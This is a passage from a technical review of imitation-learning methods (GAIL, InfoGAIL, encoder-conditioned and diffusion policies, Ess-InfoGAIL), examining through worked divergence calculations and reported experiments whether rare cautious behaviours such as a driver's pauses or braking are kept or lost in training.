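Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that InfoGAIL needs only the number of modes in advance. Li and colleagues also assume that the distribution of codes, p(c), is known before training, and they made the codes equally likely in every test. Equal probabilities suited the driving tasks, where they describe both modes as significant and either lane or side was acceptable. They do not suit a behavior that occurs on 1 percent of trips.

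Suppose half of the driver's trips through the junction are quick crossings, 49 percent are slow crossings and 1 percent include a pause. The table compares four ways to use a two-valued uniform code, assuming that D and Q are ideal and receive whole trips. The mismatch is the amount by which GAIL's objective exceeds its value under perfect imitation, and it equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training minimizes the mismatch minus λ₁ times the information.

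| What the two codes select | Overall pause rate | Information about the code (nats) | Mismatch with the driver (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go / always pause | 50% | 0.693 | 0.386 |
| Always go / pause on 2% of trips | 1% | 0.007 | 0 |
| Quick crossings / slow crossings and all pauses | 1% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Quick crossings / slow crossings, no pauses | 0% | 0.693 | 0.007 |

If one code means "pause", the car pauses on half of all trips. The car in the second row pauses at the right frequency, but its code carries almost no information about its behavior, and once λ₁ exceeds about 0.56, the car that pauses half the time scores better on the objective. Using the codes to separate quick ordinary crossings from slow ones satisfies both terms, so the objective favors that split, which leaves the pauses without a code of their own. Dropping the pauses then worsens the imitation term by 0.007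 nats, exactly as in plain GAIL, and leaves the information term unchanged. The driving experiments replaced the usual discriminator with one based on the Wasserstein distance, so these numbers don't apply to them, but the conflict between a uniform code and a rare behavior still does.

Hausman and colleagues observed this kind of splitting when they gave a policy two code values for demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. The arm still reached the target under both values, but by different routes. The same happened with several targets when there were more codes than targets. To make this splitting easier, they had used only a subset of the demonstrator's state-action pairs. The spare codes therefore went to variations on common behavior, including some the demonstrator had not deliberately shown.

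Adding more codes is an inefficient way to match the frequency of a rare behavior. If one of K equally likely codes produces a pause, the pause rate is 1/K. A rate of 1 percent therefore takes 100 codes, and the other 99 must correspond to distinguishable kinds of ordinary crossing. A two-valued code with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 would match the rate exactly, but someone would have to know the rate before training. A later section covers Ess-InfoGAIL, a variant for behaviors of unequal frequency.

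### Adding a reward for avoiding collisions

Caution can also come from outside the demonstrations. Li and colleagues added a hand-written reward, weighted by λ₀, to the imitation objective, a technique known as reward augmentation. In the turning and passing tasks, they gave the car a constant reward for every step. Since a collision or leaving the lane ended the run, this rewarded staying safe, along with anything else that lengthened a run, including waiting.

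A separate experiment, without codes, tested the effect of each training technique. The human driver supplied 20 trajectories of 500 frames, driving as fast as possible without a collision, and the added reward encouraged speed. This reward raised the full method's average distance before a collision or the end of the run from 1,124 to 1,227, compared with 1,204 for the human and 914 for plain GAIL.

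In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that when they made the reward for avoiding collisions excessively high, the car became "afraid" of the car ahead. It slowed down dramatically and turned repeatedly from side to side to increase friction. They show this in a video and give no measurements. No driver had demonstrated that maneuver, so the reward had created a new behavior instead of restoring a human one. A reward could likewise restore some caution to an imitator that has lost its pauses, but the form and amount of that caution would depend on the reward and its weight.

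### Conditioning on a whole demonstration

In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) derive the code from the demonstrations. They first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an example into a short vector and a decoder reconstructs the example from it. Their encoder reads the states of a whole demonstration and outputs a vector z. Their decoder includes a cloned policy that predicts the demonstrator's actions from the state and z.

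GAIL training follows, with z as an extra input to both the policy and the discriminator. Each round picks demonstrations at random, encodes each one as a z, and runs the policy on each z. The discriminator compares each run with the demonstration that supplied its z, so the policy's state-action pairs must resemble that demonstration rather than just any part of the data.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified version of their objective. If the encoder is ideal and so is the discriminator, the policy minimizes

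2 · (average over z of JS[P(· | z), Q(· | z)]) − log 4

where P and Q are the demonstrator's and imitator's distributions for a given z. Taken together, the demonstrations may have 60 modes. Once z has specified the style of movement, little choice remains, and each P(· | z) has close to one mode. A policy with a single bell curve of actions can fit each of these distributions, and there is no second mode to drop. One problem with many modes has become many problems with one mode each.

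At the junction, conditioning on z makes a rare choice resemble a rare situation. When z comes from a trip with a pause, every recorded example for that z contains a pause, just as every approach to the hedge does. An imitator that goes anyway incurs the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.693 nats for that z. Averaged over all trips, the divergence is 0.0069 nats, twice the value without conditioning and the same as for the hedge. The policy must still try pausing before it can earn the reward, but Wang and colleagues also help with this by adding the cloned policy's average action to that of the new policy, so training starts from actions close to the demonstrated ones.

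This arrangement also requires no estimate of how common each behavior is. A faithful policy pauses on 1 percent of runs if the user encodes trips drawn at random from the recordings, and never pauses if the user encodes only ordinary trips. A later section covers Burn-InfoGAIL, which infers a code from the first part of a recorded drive, along with other models of human drivers.

For their main test, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies for a two-legged walker, with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 meters per second. The policies also developed distinctive gaits. Each supplied 20 ten-second trajectories, for a total of 1,200. Plain GAIL with the same architecture and settings blended different behaviors together and showed "dramatically less diversity". Wang and colleagues supported this with a video but gave no diversity score. Using 660 trajectories, they measured how closely each run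 matched the speed of the demonstration it was imitating, and found a much closer match with the adversarial stage than with the cloned policy alone. The adversarial stage also reduced how often a simulated humanoid fell.

All of this depends on z recording whether the driver paused. An autoencoder is trained with a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed or learned distribution. For cloned policies with such a code, Datres and colleagues prove that distinguishing K equally common modes without error takes at least log K nats of information about the action. They also prove that the penalty limits this information to a constant divided by β, so a large enough β makes it impossible to preserve the modes. They conclude that the default β of 10 in ACT, a well-known robot policy, is likely to produce policies with a single mode.

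A simple calculation suggests that the penalty removes rare modes first. Suppose going and pausing are two actions one unit apart, and the decoder minimizes squared error. If the two are equally common, recording which one occurred takes 0.693 nats per trip and removes an average squared error of 0.25. If pauses make up 1 percent of trips, recording it takes 0.056 nats and removes an error of 0.0099. Each nat then removes about half as much error, so for some values of β, recording the action lowers the total loss when the two are equally common but raises it when pauses are rare.

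### Later tests of both kinds of code

Other researchers have had less success with codes. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared InfoGAIL and encoder-conditioned GAIL with their own method. They matched each code to the demonstrated mode that suited it best, then scored each run with the reward for that mode. A policy scores well only if it separates the modes and carries out all of them.

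| Task | Demonstrator | InfoGAIL | Encoder-conditioned GAIL | SOG-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles | 998 | 766 | 912 | 992 |
| Four-legged robot, six directions | 1,032 | −15 | −573 | 1,073 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 6,207 | 1,334 | 2,285 | 5,996 |

The first row covers the task that Li and colleagues used to introduce InfoGAIL. In another test, a robot arm had to reach points spread evenly through a cube. Given a demonstration to copy, encoder-conditioned GAIL hit the right point 18.6 percent of the time, and SOG-BC hit it every time. Vahabpour and colleagues tried weights between 0.01 and 1 for InfoGAIL's information term and reported each method's best training iteration, so a single poor setting is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

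SOG, short for self-organizing generative model, has neither an encoder nor a posterior network. For each demonstrated trajectory, training tries the available codes, keeps the one under which the policy's predictions are closest to the recorded actions, and adjusts the policy to predict better with that code. This version is behavior cloning and is called SOG-BC. A second version, SOG-GAIL, adds the adversarial objective. It scored slightly lower on most tasks but handled unfamiliar states better. When Vahabpour and colleagues changed the code mid-run, the four-legged robot trained with SOG-BC often fell over at sharp turns, while the one trained with SOG-GAIL did not. They attribute the good results to SOG learning its modes through cloning, whereas the older methods alter GAIL's own optimization.

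Because SOG is a form of cloning, recorded pauses influence its training even if the policy never pauses. But the pauses may not get their own code. With two codes and squared error, using one for pauses reduces the error more than using both to separate quick from slow crossings only if a pause differs from an ordinary crossing about five times as much as quick and slow crossings differ from each other. A full stop might well differ that much, but a slight hesitation might not. If the pauses do get a code, drawing the two codes equally often would again make the car pause half the time.

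Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) reward variety directly in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*. They want a collection of policies that differ in some chosen measure, such as the share of time each foot of a walking robot touches the ground. They divide the range of this measure into cells and add a bonus of 1/(1 + p) to the imitation reward, where p is the share of past visits that fell in the current cell. If pausing had its own cell with 1 percent of the visits, its bonus would be 0.99, against 0.50 for going. The bonus keeps favoring rare behavior even after the policy has reached the driver's own rate. The method is also meant to produce behaviors beyond those in the demonstrations, which is a drawback if the aim is to be about as safe as the demonstrator.

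### Diffusion policies and measured coverage

A diffusion policy can represent several separate modes without a code, because different starting noise can lead to different actions. Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *DPAIL*, combine such a policy with adversarial training. Earlier methods had used diffusion models only in the discriminator. DPAIL builds the discriminator out of two versions of the policy:

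D(τ) = p_new(τ) / (p_new(τ) + p_old(τ))

Here p_old is the current policy's distribution over trajectories and p_new is the one being trained. Training D to separate demonstrations from the current policy's runs pushes p_new toward the demonstrator's distribution, because D classifies best when p_new matches that distribution. The trained p_new then becomes the next policy, with no reinforcement learning step. Calculating exact probabilities for a diffusion model requires too much computation, so Choi and colleagues derive a lower bound from the model's errors in predicting noise.

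With this design, the first update in the two-choice junction example has strength (p − q)/2, where p is the driver's pause rate and q is the policy's, on the same scale as the corrections in the previous section. That is half the correction in behavior cloning, and it doesn't fade as q approaches zero. At q = 0.000001 it is about 0.005, compared with 0.0000085 in GAIL. GAIL's signal therefore fades because GAIL trains on a reward for the policy's own actions, and an adversarial method can avoid this. The calculation uses exact probabilities, so DPAIL itself may behave differently.

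Choi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots that could run in different directions or head for different goals, and on mazes with several goals. Each cell of the table gives a score followed by the entropy of the modes used. A score of 1 means that the policy roughly matched the demonstrator or always reached a goal, which it can do using only one mode. Entropy is measured with natural logarithms, so an even split between two modes gives 0.69 and an even split among eight gives 2.08.

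| Task | Modes | GAIL | InfoGAIL | Cloned diffusion policy | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 1.01 / 0.58 | 1.02 / 0.61 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.41 |
| AntGoal | 8 | 0.57 / 1.51 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.22 / 1.52 | 0.67 / 1.73 |
| Large maze | 5 | 0.94 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 1.05 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.04 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL performed almost as well as the demonstrator but ran in only one direction in every test. Two methods with a diffusion model in the discriminator did the same or nearly the same, which suggests that a better discriminator doesn't help if the policy is a single bell curve. InfoGAIL kept more variety but performed worse. Choi and colleagues gave it eight codes on every task, even those with two modes.

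High entropy can also mean failure. On a task where a four-legged robot ran in one of four directions, GAIL scored 0.01 with an entropy of 1.19 because its movements were close to random. Entropy is also misleading when a behavior is rare. If a driver pauses on 1 percent of trips, a perfect imitator has an entropy of 0.056, while an imitator that pauses on half of all trips has the maximum. Choi and colleagues mention cautious and aggressive grasping as an example of human variety but did not test it. Their demonstrations for the simulated robots had ten trajectories for every mode.

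With few denoising steps, DPAIL reproduced only a few dominant modes. Using more steps, up to 50, raised the entropy but left the score nearly unchanged. Someone who used fewer steps to save computing time and checked only the score would not notice the missing modes.

Even a diffusion policy may learn only one action per situation if the data show only one. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* by cloning a program that chose among four equally likely modes. They used 1,000 recorded actions in total and varied how many belonged to the same observation. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy memorized that action, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no more modes. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it used all four modes evenly. The difference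 disappeared when the total reached 100,000 actions, because the policy then generalized between similar observations.

If the policy memorized the driver's behavior at the junction, it would always pause on the recorded approaches where the driver had happened to pause and never on the others. Its overall pause rate across all the recorded approaches would still match the driver's. Recording several actions from the same state would help, but a behavior that occurs 1 percent of the time has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in ten repetitions. Collecting such data also took Chia and colleagues about 30 times as much computation in a simulated truck-unloading task, even though their demonstrator was a planning program that could be run again from the same state.

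With enough balanced data, many methods cover nearly every mode. Datres and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 demonstrations of each of four navigation tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 equally common routes. In every task, their diffusion policy completed at least 95 percent of the routes at least once. On the two tasks with 16 routes, however, only 41 and 44 percent of its runs succeeded. They attribute such failures to the smoothness of the function that turns noise into actions. Nearby noise values lead to nearby actions, so between two separate modes the function must either change very steeply or pass through actions that belong to neither. At the junction, these in-between actions would produce the runs that roll across the line at walking pace.

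Their experiment with a surgical robot shows that a policy can have a high success rate without covering all the demonstrated behaviors. The robot had to grasp a piece of model bowel on one side or the other of a sensitive spot, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. A policy that could predict only one action for each state averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. One of the policies with a latent code collapsed to a single side during training but still succeeded in 85 percent of its trials.

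## When dropping a mode is the safer outcome: steering around an obstacle

The surgical robot did far better with one grasp than with an average of two. In 2019, Ke and colleagues had already argued more generally that when a demonstrator has several good ways to do a task and no preference among them, learning one of these modes is enough, and that trying to keep them all can produce behavior worse than any of them. In their example, an expert who meets a tree steers left half the time and right half the time.

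### One bell curve and two ways around a tree

In this example, the policy draws its steering from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a fixed variance. Training can move the curve but can't split it in two, so the policy can't match the expert. Every divergence stays above zero, and the choice of divergence determines which mismatch counts as smallest.

Suppose the expert passes two meters to the left or right of the trunk, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters on each side. The table gives the divergence, in nats, for a narrow and a wide policy, each aimed either at the tree or at the right-hand path.

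| Standard deviation of the policy | Center of the curve | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | the tree | 7.3 | 0.61 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 m | right-hand path | 15.3 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 2 m | the tree | 0.72 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 m | right-hand path | 1.2 | 0.27 | 4.1 |

With a fixed variance, minimizing forward KL minimizes the average squared distance from the expert's positions to the center of the curve. The best center is the average of those positions, which is at the trunk. The narrow policy then passes within half a meter of the trunk on 68 percent of its runs, compared with about 0.1 percent for the expert. If the variance were also fitted, forward KL would widen the policy to a standard deviation of about 2.1 meters, still centered on the trunk.

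Reverse KL averages over the positions the policy visits. A narrow policy aimed at the tree spends most of its time where the expert almost never goes, so its divergence is large. A policy that keeps to the right visits positions that the expert visits half as often, so its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The argument does not hold for the wide policy. All three divergences favor centering it on the tree, because a wide curve centered on the right would extend far beyond the expert's path. Committing to one side requires a policy precise enough to stay there. Ke and colleagues likewise found that reverse KL stopped favoring a single mode at the highest noise settings.

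They call the committed policy's failure predictable and safe for many tasks, since the demonstrator has already produced similar trajectories. They limit the claim to some imitation tasks, "when the dominant mode is desirable". Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, also consider a policy trained with reverse KL safer because it avoids behavior very unlike the demonstrations, though it may lack the expert's variety. They use reverse KL for their own method.

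A car that could pass a tree on either side may hit it if it takes too long to choose. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey of controllers that plan by sampling possible actions, notes that even methods that cover several modes eventually settle on one. This can take too long in a fast-changing environment, so the survey recommends explicit mode-seeking to prevent "dangerous hesitation".

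### What Ke and colleagues tested

Their simplest experiment has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chooses a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner has three possible policies: always choose a, always choose b, or choose a and b 28 percent of the time each and c the remaining 44 percent.

Forward KL is 0.58 nats for the blend and infinite for either committed policy, so minimizing it favors the blend. Reverse KL is infinite for the blend and 0.69 for a committed policy, so minimizing it favors committing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimizes, is 0.184 for the blend and 0.216 for a committed policy, so it favors the blend, which takes the forbidden action almost half the time. This result depends on the chosen probabilities, and Jensen–Shannon would favor committing if the blend took a and b less than 25 percent of the time each, and so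 took c more than half the time.

The second experiment used a grid of nine squares with an undesirable center square and some randomness in movement. Ke and colleagues listed every policy that picks one of four directions in each square and calculated its exact divergence from the expert. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes. The best policies under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon interpolated between routes, which Ke and colleagues describe as unsafe. Training by policy gradient, with an adversarial estimate of each divergence, produced the same difference between reverse KL and the other two in both environments.

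Their larger experiments, on six simulated robots, could not test the argument because the demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning and had only one mode. Training also got stuck so often that they mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 0.2. With that change, minimizing reverse KL led to higher reward than GAIL on three robots and about the same on the other three. In *f-GAIL*, Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage on a simulated walker, where both methods reached only 30 to 70 percent of the expert's score. A method that learned its divergence during training reached 80 to 95 percent.

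*ABC*, by Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, provides some further support. They added elements of GAN training to behavior cloning with a Gaussian policy, which made the policy seek a mode instead of the mean. The method outperformed ordinary cloning on toy problems and on a task based on the one-legged Hopper.

The argument has still been influential. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the first reason for using reverse KL. The method in that paper trains a collection of policies and uses one, chosen at random, for each entire run. In principle, the collection could pass the tree on the left in some runs and on the right in others, even if each policy always took the same side.

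### Whether GAIL covers modes or seeks them

Ke and colleagues say that GAIL's objective covers modes and ends up interpolating between them, but Wang and colleagues, who conditioned GAIL on an encoded demonstration, call it mode-seeking. The disagreement persists in later surveys and comparisons. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a GAIL policy that averages strategies, whereas *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes one that narrows to a few trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator.

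Most of the measurements in the previous section fit the second description. Hausman and colleagues' arm reached only one of two targets, and Choi and colleagues' HalfCheetah policy ran in only one direction. Ke and colleagues cite the swerve reported in InfoGAIL as a sign of interpolation, but InfoGAIL attributes it to a discriminator limited to single state-action pairs, an explanation that doesn't depend on Jensen–Shannon divergence covering modes.

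Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the objective from the policy class and the training process. Arenz and Neumann point out that perfect imitation minimizes all these divergences if the policy can match the expert exactly.

If the policy can't match the expert, the outcome depends on which compromises it can represent. In the three-action experiment, where the blend took the expert's actions 56 percent of the time, Jensen–Shannon gave the same result as forward KL. For the narrow steering policy, whose blend almost never did what the expert does, it gave the same result as reverse KL. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence "may fall into either behavior class". GAIL's tendency to learn one running direction on HalfCheetah is therefore compatible with their theory, since a blend of forward and backward running would probably resemble neither.

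Implementations also differ in the reward they compute from the discriminator. Arenz and Neumann show that the discriminator's log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), converge to the logarithm of the expert's density divided by the policy's. Using the log-odds as the reward minimizes reverse KL, even if the discriminator trains with GAIL's usual loss. Two programs with identical discriminators can therefore minimize different divergences. The same name can also refer to different divergences. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* applies the term "reverse KL" to the function x log x, which gives forward KL under Ke and colleagues' definition.

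Training can turn a mode-covering objective into one that drops modes. In an appendix, Ke and colleagues consider estimating a divergence from samples of the learner's behavior. No samples come from a mode that the learner omits, so the estimate misses the penalty for omitting it. In their experiments, the policies with the lowest estimated forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences often had much larger true divergences. GAIL's discriminator receives the expert's samples, but its policy update does not, as in the junction example.

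*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), a theoretical paper on language models, describes a related difficulty for a student model that learns from a teacher model and may be too small to copy it fully. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's behaviors that it can represent. But if the student generates the training examples and the teacher supplies only the probability of each action taken, the student may never try the actions the teacher prefers, so learning can require many more examples than if the teacher generated them.

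Liu and colleagues also construct a problem with two candidate policies in which training with common objectives can keep the much worse one. The worse policy often visits a state where the better one would perform badly, so the data it collects make the better policy look inferior, even though the better policy would rarely reach that state. Choosing reverse KL as the objective therefore does not guarantee that training will find the policy with the lowest reverse KL.

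*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* most clearly separates training from the other two factors. In its experiments, diffusion policies trained on balanced data pushed a T-shaped block almost exclusively in one direction. To test whether diffusion itself was the cause, Zhang and colleagues calculated an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations and sampled from it in the same way. It used both directions about equally. From 256 noise samples, it produced actions matching 174 different recorded sequences, while the trained policies matched an average of 2.6 from the same noise.

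They then kept the data, network and form of loss the same and changed only how training paired noise with actions. Ordinary training pairs them at random. Their version starts that way, then pairs each action sequence in a batch with nearby noise, so that different modes start from different regions of the noise. The share of the less common direction rose from 2.4 to 35 percent. This experiment has no discriminator, so it doesn't establish what happens in GAIL, but it does show that a suitable objective and a flexible policy aren't always enough to keep every mode.

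### Brake or continue

The tree example has two equally common modes, and either one avoids the tree. Suppose instead that in the same recorded state a driver brakes on 5 percent of approaches and continues on 95 percent. If the policy has to commit to one action, the reverse KL is 0.05 nats for continuing and 3.0 for braking. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.018 nats for continuing and 0.59 for braking. Minimizing either divergence therefore removes the braking mode.

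Averaging doesn't preserve the protection either. If drivers brake at 6 meters per second squared on the rare approaches where they brake, the mean over all approaches is 0.3. From 54 kilometers per hour, braking at 6 stops the car in about 19 meters, while braking at the mean rate would take 375. An imitator that averages therefore hardly differs here from one that always continues, whereas at the tree, dropping a mode was much safer than averaging.

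A policy that can represent both actions does not have to average them or drop one. Forward KL then no longer favors averaging, and it penalizes dropping either action. The safety argument for reverse KL is therefore strongest for limited policies, such as a single bell curve, and much weaker for policies flexible enough to brake sometimes and continue at other times.

The demonstrator having produced similar trajectories also doesn't show that a committed policy is safe here. The driver continued on many recorded approaches and nothing went wrong, but this was partly because the driver braked on the others. The recordings therefore don't show that continuing is safe on every approach.

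*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that mode-seeking can be desirable when the goal is to imitate some aspects of demonstrations perfectly and discard others. However, reverse KL favors behavior that is common and that the policy can represent, regardless of danger. Further training with a task reward can add another preference. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, a robot policy fine-tuned on an obstacle-avoidance task kept a high success rate but lost its variety of routes, probably because training favored shorter ones. Braking usually makes a trip longer, so a similar preference would discourage it.

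How much protection the imitator loses by dropping the brake depends on why the driver braked. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 5 percent of approaches, the driver brakes only then, and the recordings don't include pedestrians. An imitator that matches the driver's braking frequency brakes on a random 5 percent of approaches, and so for only one pedestrian in 20. An imitator that always continues loses that remaining protection too, but most of the protection was already lost because the recordings left out the pedestrians.

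If the recordings do include the pedestrian and the policy can detect one, the case is like the hedge, and reverse KL favors caution because it heavily penalizes behavior that is absent from the recordings.

Some precautions work even if their timing is random. Suppose that on 5 percent of trips, the driver brakes on an empty road just to test the brakes. The driver then finds a fault after 20 trips on average. With an imitator that always continues, the fault goes unnoticed until the first time the car has to stop. The protection comes from how often the driver tests the brakes, so dropping this rare mode removes all of it.

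Committing to one mode is therefore justified when each mode is safe on its own in the same circumstances. At the tree, passing left and passing right are both safe. Continuing is not safe at a junction where an unrecorded pedestrian may step out, nor is it safe to always continue and never test the brakes.

The condition also has to hold after training. If a fallen branch blocks the right-hand path, a policy that learned only to go right hits it, even though the demonstrations included a way around. Datres and colleagues make the same point about robot arms that can reach a position with several joint arrangements. Keeping only one avoids invalid averages, but it removes alternatives the arm may later need because of an obstacle or a joint limit. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to preserve modes, although they tested only situations in which every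 demonstrated mode was possible. They measured how many options the policy kept, but not how often an extra option would have prevented a failure.

Restoring a mode also doesn't ensure that the policy performs it well. In one simulated task, a robot had to rotate an object bearing a QR code, using either arm and either of two directions. The ordinary policy never used one of the four combinations and succeeded 87 percent of the time. The new training method restored the missing combination, but it worked in only 40 percent of attempts, and overall success fell to 73 percent. On a real humanoid robot that placed fruit on a plate, success fell from 75 to 60 percent when training restored the use of both hands. Restored braking could be unreliable in the same way, so a test that counts only how often the policy tries to brake would overstate the protection.

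## When some demonstrated behaviors are much rarer than others

In most of the experiments described so far, every mode was about equally common in the demonstrations. These experiments show that imitators lose modes, but not whether they are more likely to lose a rare mode than a common one. Image generators sometimes lose content simply because it is rare, as happened with the green digits. The most direct test for imitators is in *Ess-InfoGAIL* (2023), where Fu, Tang and colleagues made some behaviors up to 200 times rarer than others and measured the effect on InfoGAIL and on their own new method.

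### Learning how common each behavior is

InfoGAIL normally draws its codes with equal probability, which suits a 1 percent behavior badly. Ess-InfoGAIL changes this and two other things.

The first change is to label between 0.5 and 2 percent of the demonstrations with the behavior they contain. The network that infers the code from a state-action pair trains on these labeled pairs as an ordinary classifier, and it also rewards the policy for making its code recognizable. Unlike InfoGAIL's network, it can therefore recognize a pause before the policy has ever paused. Each time the policy receives the code for pausing and does not pause, it loses reward.

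The second change lets training adjust the probability of each code. Picking one code out of K is an all-or-nothing step, so there is no gradient to indicate how a slightly different probability would have changed the behavior. Fu and colleagues replace the pick with a blend in which one code dominates, known as a Gumbel-Softmax sample:

c_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/T) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/T)

Here p_i is the probability of code i, g_i is random noise, and T is a temperature, set to 0.1 in the experiments. The lower the temperature, the closer the blend is to a single code. Since the blend varies smoothly with each p_i, training can adjust the probabilities so that the policy's state-action pairs better match the demonstrator's. At the junction, training could lower the share of trips that use the pausing code from 50 percent to 1 percent without anyone supplying the rate.

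The third change uses the unlabeled demonstrations in a regularization term that pushes the classifier to be confident about each unlabeled pair while keeping its average predictions close to the learned code probabilities. As the objective is written, this term also pulls the code probabilities toward the frequencies that the classifier estimates from the recordings. With two behaviors, the strength of this pull equals the gap between a code's learned probability and its estimated frequency. Unlike the GAIL correction in the junction example, the pull therefore does not fade as a code becomes rare.

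However, classifier errors can distort those frequencies. On the robot-arm task described next, the classifier was nearly 92 percent accurate when labels covered 0.5 percent of the data. If the driver's true pause rate were 1 percent, a classifier that mislabeled 8 percent of pauses and 8 percent of ordinary crossings would estimate it at about 9 percent.

### A robot arm with six targets

The main test used Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that must move its tip to a target. Fu and colleagues placed six targets evenly around a circle and removed the target's position from the policy's observations. The same state could therefore lead to any of the six targets, so the test involved rare choices rather than rare situations. Two targets were common in the demonstrations, two appeared a tenth as often, and the last two were even rarer. GAIL and InfoGAIL reached only a few of the six.

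The score is normalized mutual information, which measures how much the code reveals about which behavior the policy produces. It ranges from 0, when the code makes no difference, to 1, when each code produces its own behavior.

| Most common to rarest | Share of each of the two rarest targets | InfoGAIL | Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:1 | 2.2% | 0.328 | 0.704 |
| 40:1 | 1.1% | 0.317 | 0.693 |
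| 100:1 | 0.45% | 0.301 | 0.662 |
| 200:1 | 0.23% | 0.291 | 0.625 |

Both methods get slightly worse as the rarest targets become rarer. A tenfold increase in imbalance lowers InfoGAIL's score by 0.037, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.040 across training runs at 200:1. Ess-InfoGAIL's score falls more clearly, by 0.079, but remains far above InfoGAIL's best result.

InfoGAIL was already doing badly at 20:1, so rarity beyond that ratio explains little of its failure. It did no better when the demonstrations contained only two targets, one much rarer than the other (0.329). The experiment had no run with equally common targets, but Hausman and colleagues' closely related method reached all four of its targets when trained on balanced demonstrations, although with a different arm and setup. Most of the decline in performance may happen between 1:1 and 20:1, a range that Fu and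 colleagues did not test.

The score is also poor at detecting the loss of rare behaviors. A policy could reach the four more common targets perfectly but go to a common one whenever it is given the code for either of the rarest two. If the test draws each code as often as its target occurs in the demonstrations, and the score divides the mutual information by the average of the two entropies, a common choice, this policy would score 0.92 at an imbalance of 20:1 and 0.99 at 200:1. The score would therefore rise as the missing behaviors became rarer. With equally likely codes, as in InfoGAIL, the policy would score 0.82 at any imbalance, so a score near 0.3 suggests that InfoGAIL had trouble with the common targets too.

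The score also doesn't reflect how often the policy produces each behavior. A car with one code for going and one for pausing would score 1 even if it paused on half of all trips. With ten trained policies per setting and 50 episodes per policy, rates would be hard to estimate anyway. At 200:1, a policy that chose targets at the demonstrated rates would go to each of the rarest targets about once in all 500 episodes.

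There is no published breakdown by target, but the average task reward, which counts all six targets equally, gives some indication. The table compares methods at 100:1.

| Method | Labeled data | Code probabilities | Separation score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | none | no codes | 0.153 | 0.189 |
| InfoGAIL | none | fixed and equal | 0.301 | 0.223 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | learned | 0.311 | 0.261 |
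| ACGAIL | all | from labels | 0.537 | 0.616 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned probabilities | 0.5% | fixed | 0.607 | 0.868 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5% | learned | 0.662 | 0.933 |

If the maximum reward is 1 for every target, a policy that failed completely on two of the six could average at most 0.67, and an average of 0.933 means no target fell below about 0.6. Ess-InfoGAIL could evidently reach the rare targets when directed to them. Separation scores and average rewards can also differ widely. On a simpler task with four circular paths, two of them 20 times rarer than the others, InfoGAIL had a respectable separation score of 0.742 but an average reward of only 0.155.

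### What the labels contribute

Elastic-InfoGAIL learns the code probabilities, the change aimed most directly at imbalance, but it uses no labels and scored barely higher than InfoGAIL. Using labels without learning the probabilities roughly doubled the score.

How the labels were distributed may matter more than how many there were. ACGAIL had a label for every demonstration but did worse than Ess-InfoGAIL, which had labels for only 0.5 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that imbalanced training data harmed ACGAIL's classifier, whereas Ess-InfoGAIL's classifier was given equal amounts of each behavior. By their figures, 0.5 percent of the Reacher data is about ten labeled episodes per target, while at 200:1 the unlabeled data contained about two episodes of each of the rarest targets. The classifier therefore had several times as many examples of the rare behaviors as the discriminator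 did, and the test at 200:1 was less severe than the ratio suggests.

Fu and colleagues could easily obtain balanced labels because they had trained a separate demonstrator for each target and could take as many examples from each as they liked. With recordings of a real driver, someone would have to know that the pauses exist and then find them. If pauses occur in 1 percent of trips, finding ten means looking through about 1,000 trips on average. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the number of categories in advance and some labeled data for each one. A hesitation that nobody has noticed gets neither a label nor a code, and the person preparing the data is most likely to overlook the rarest behaviors.

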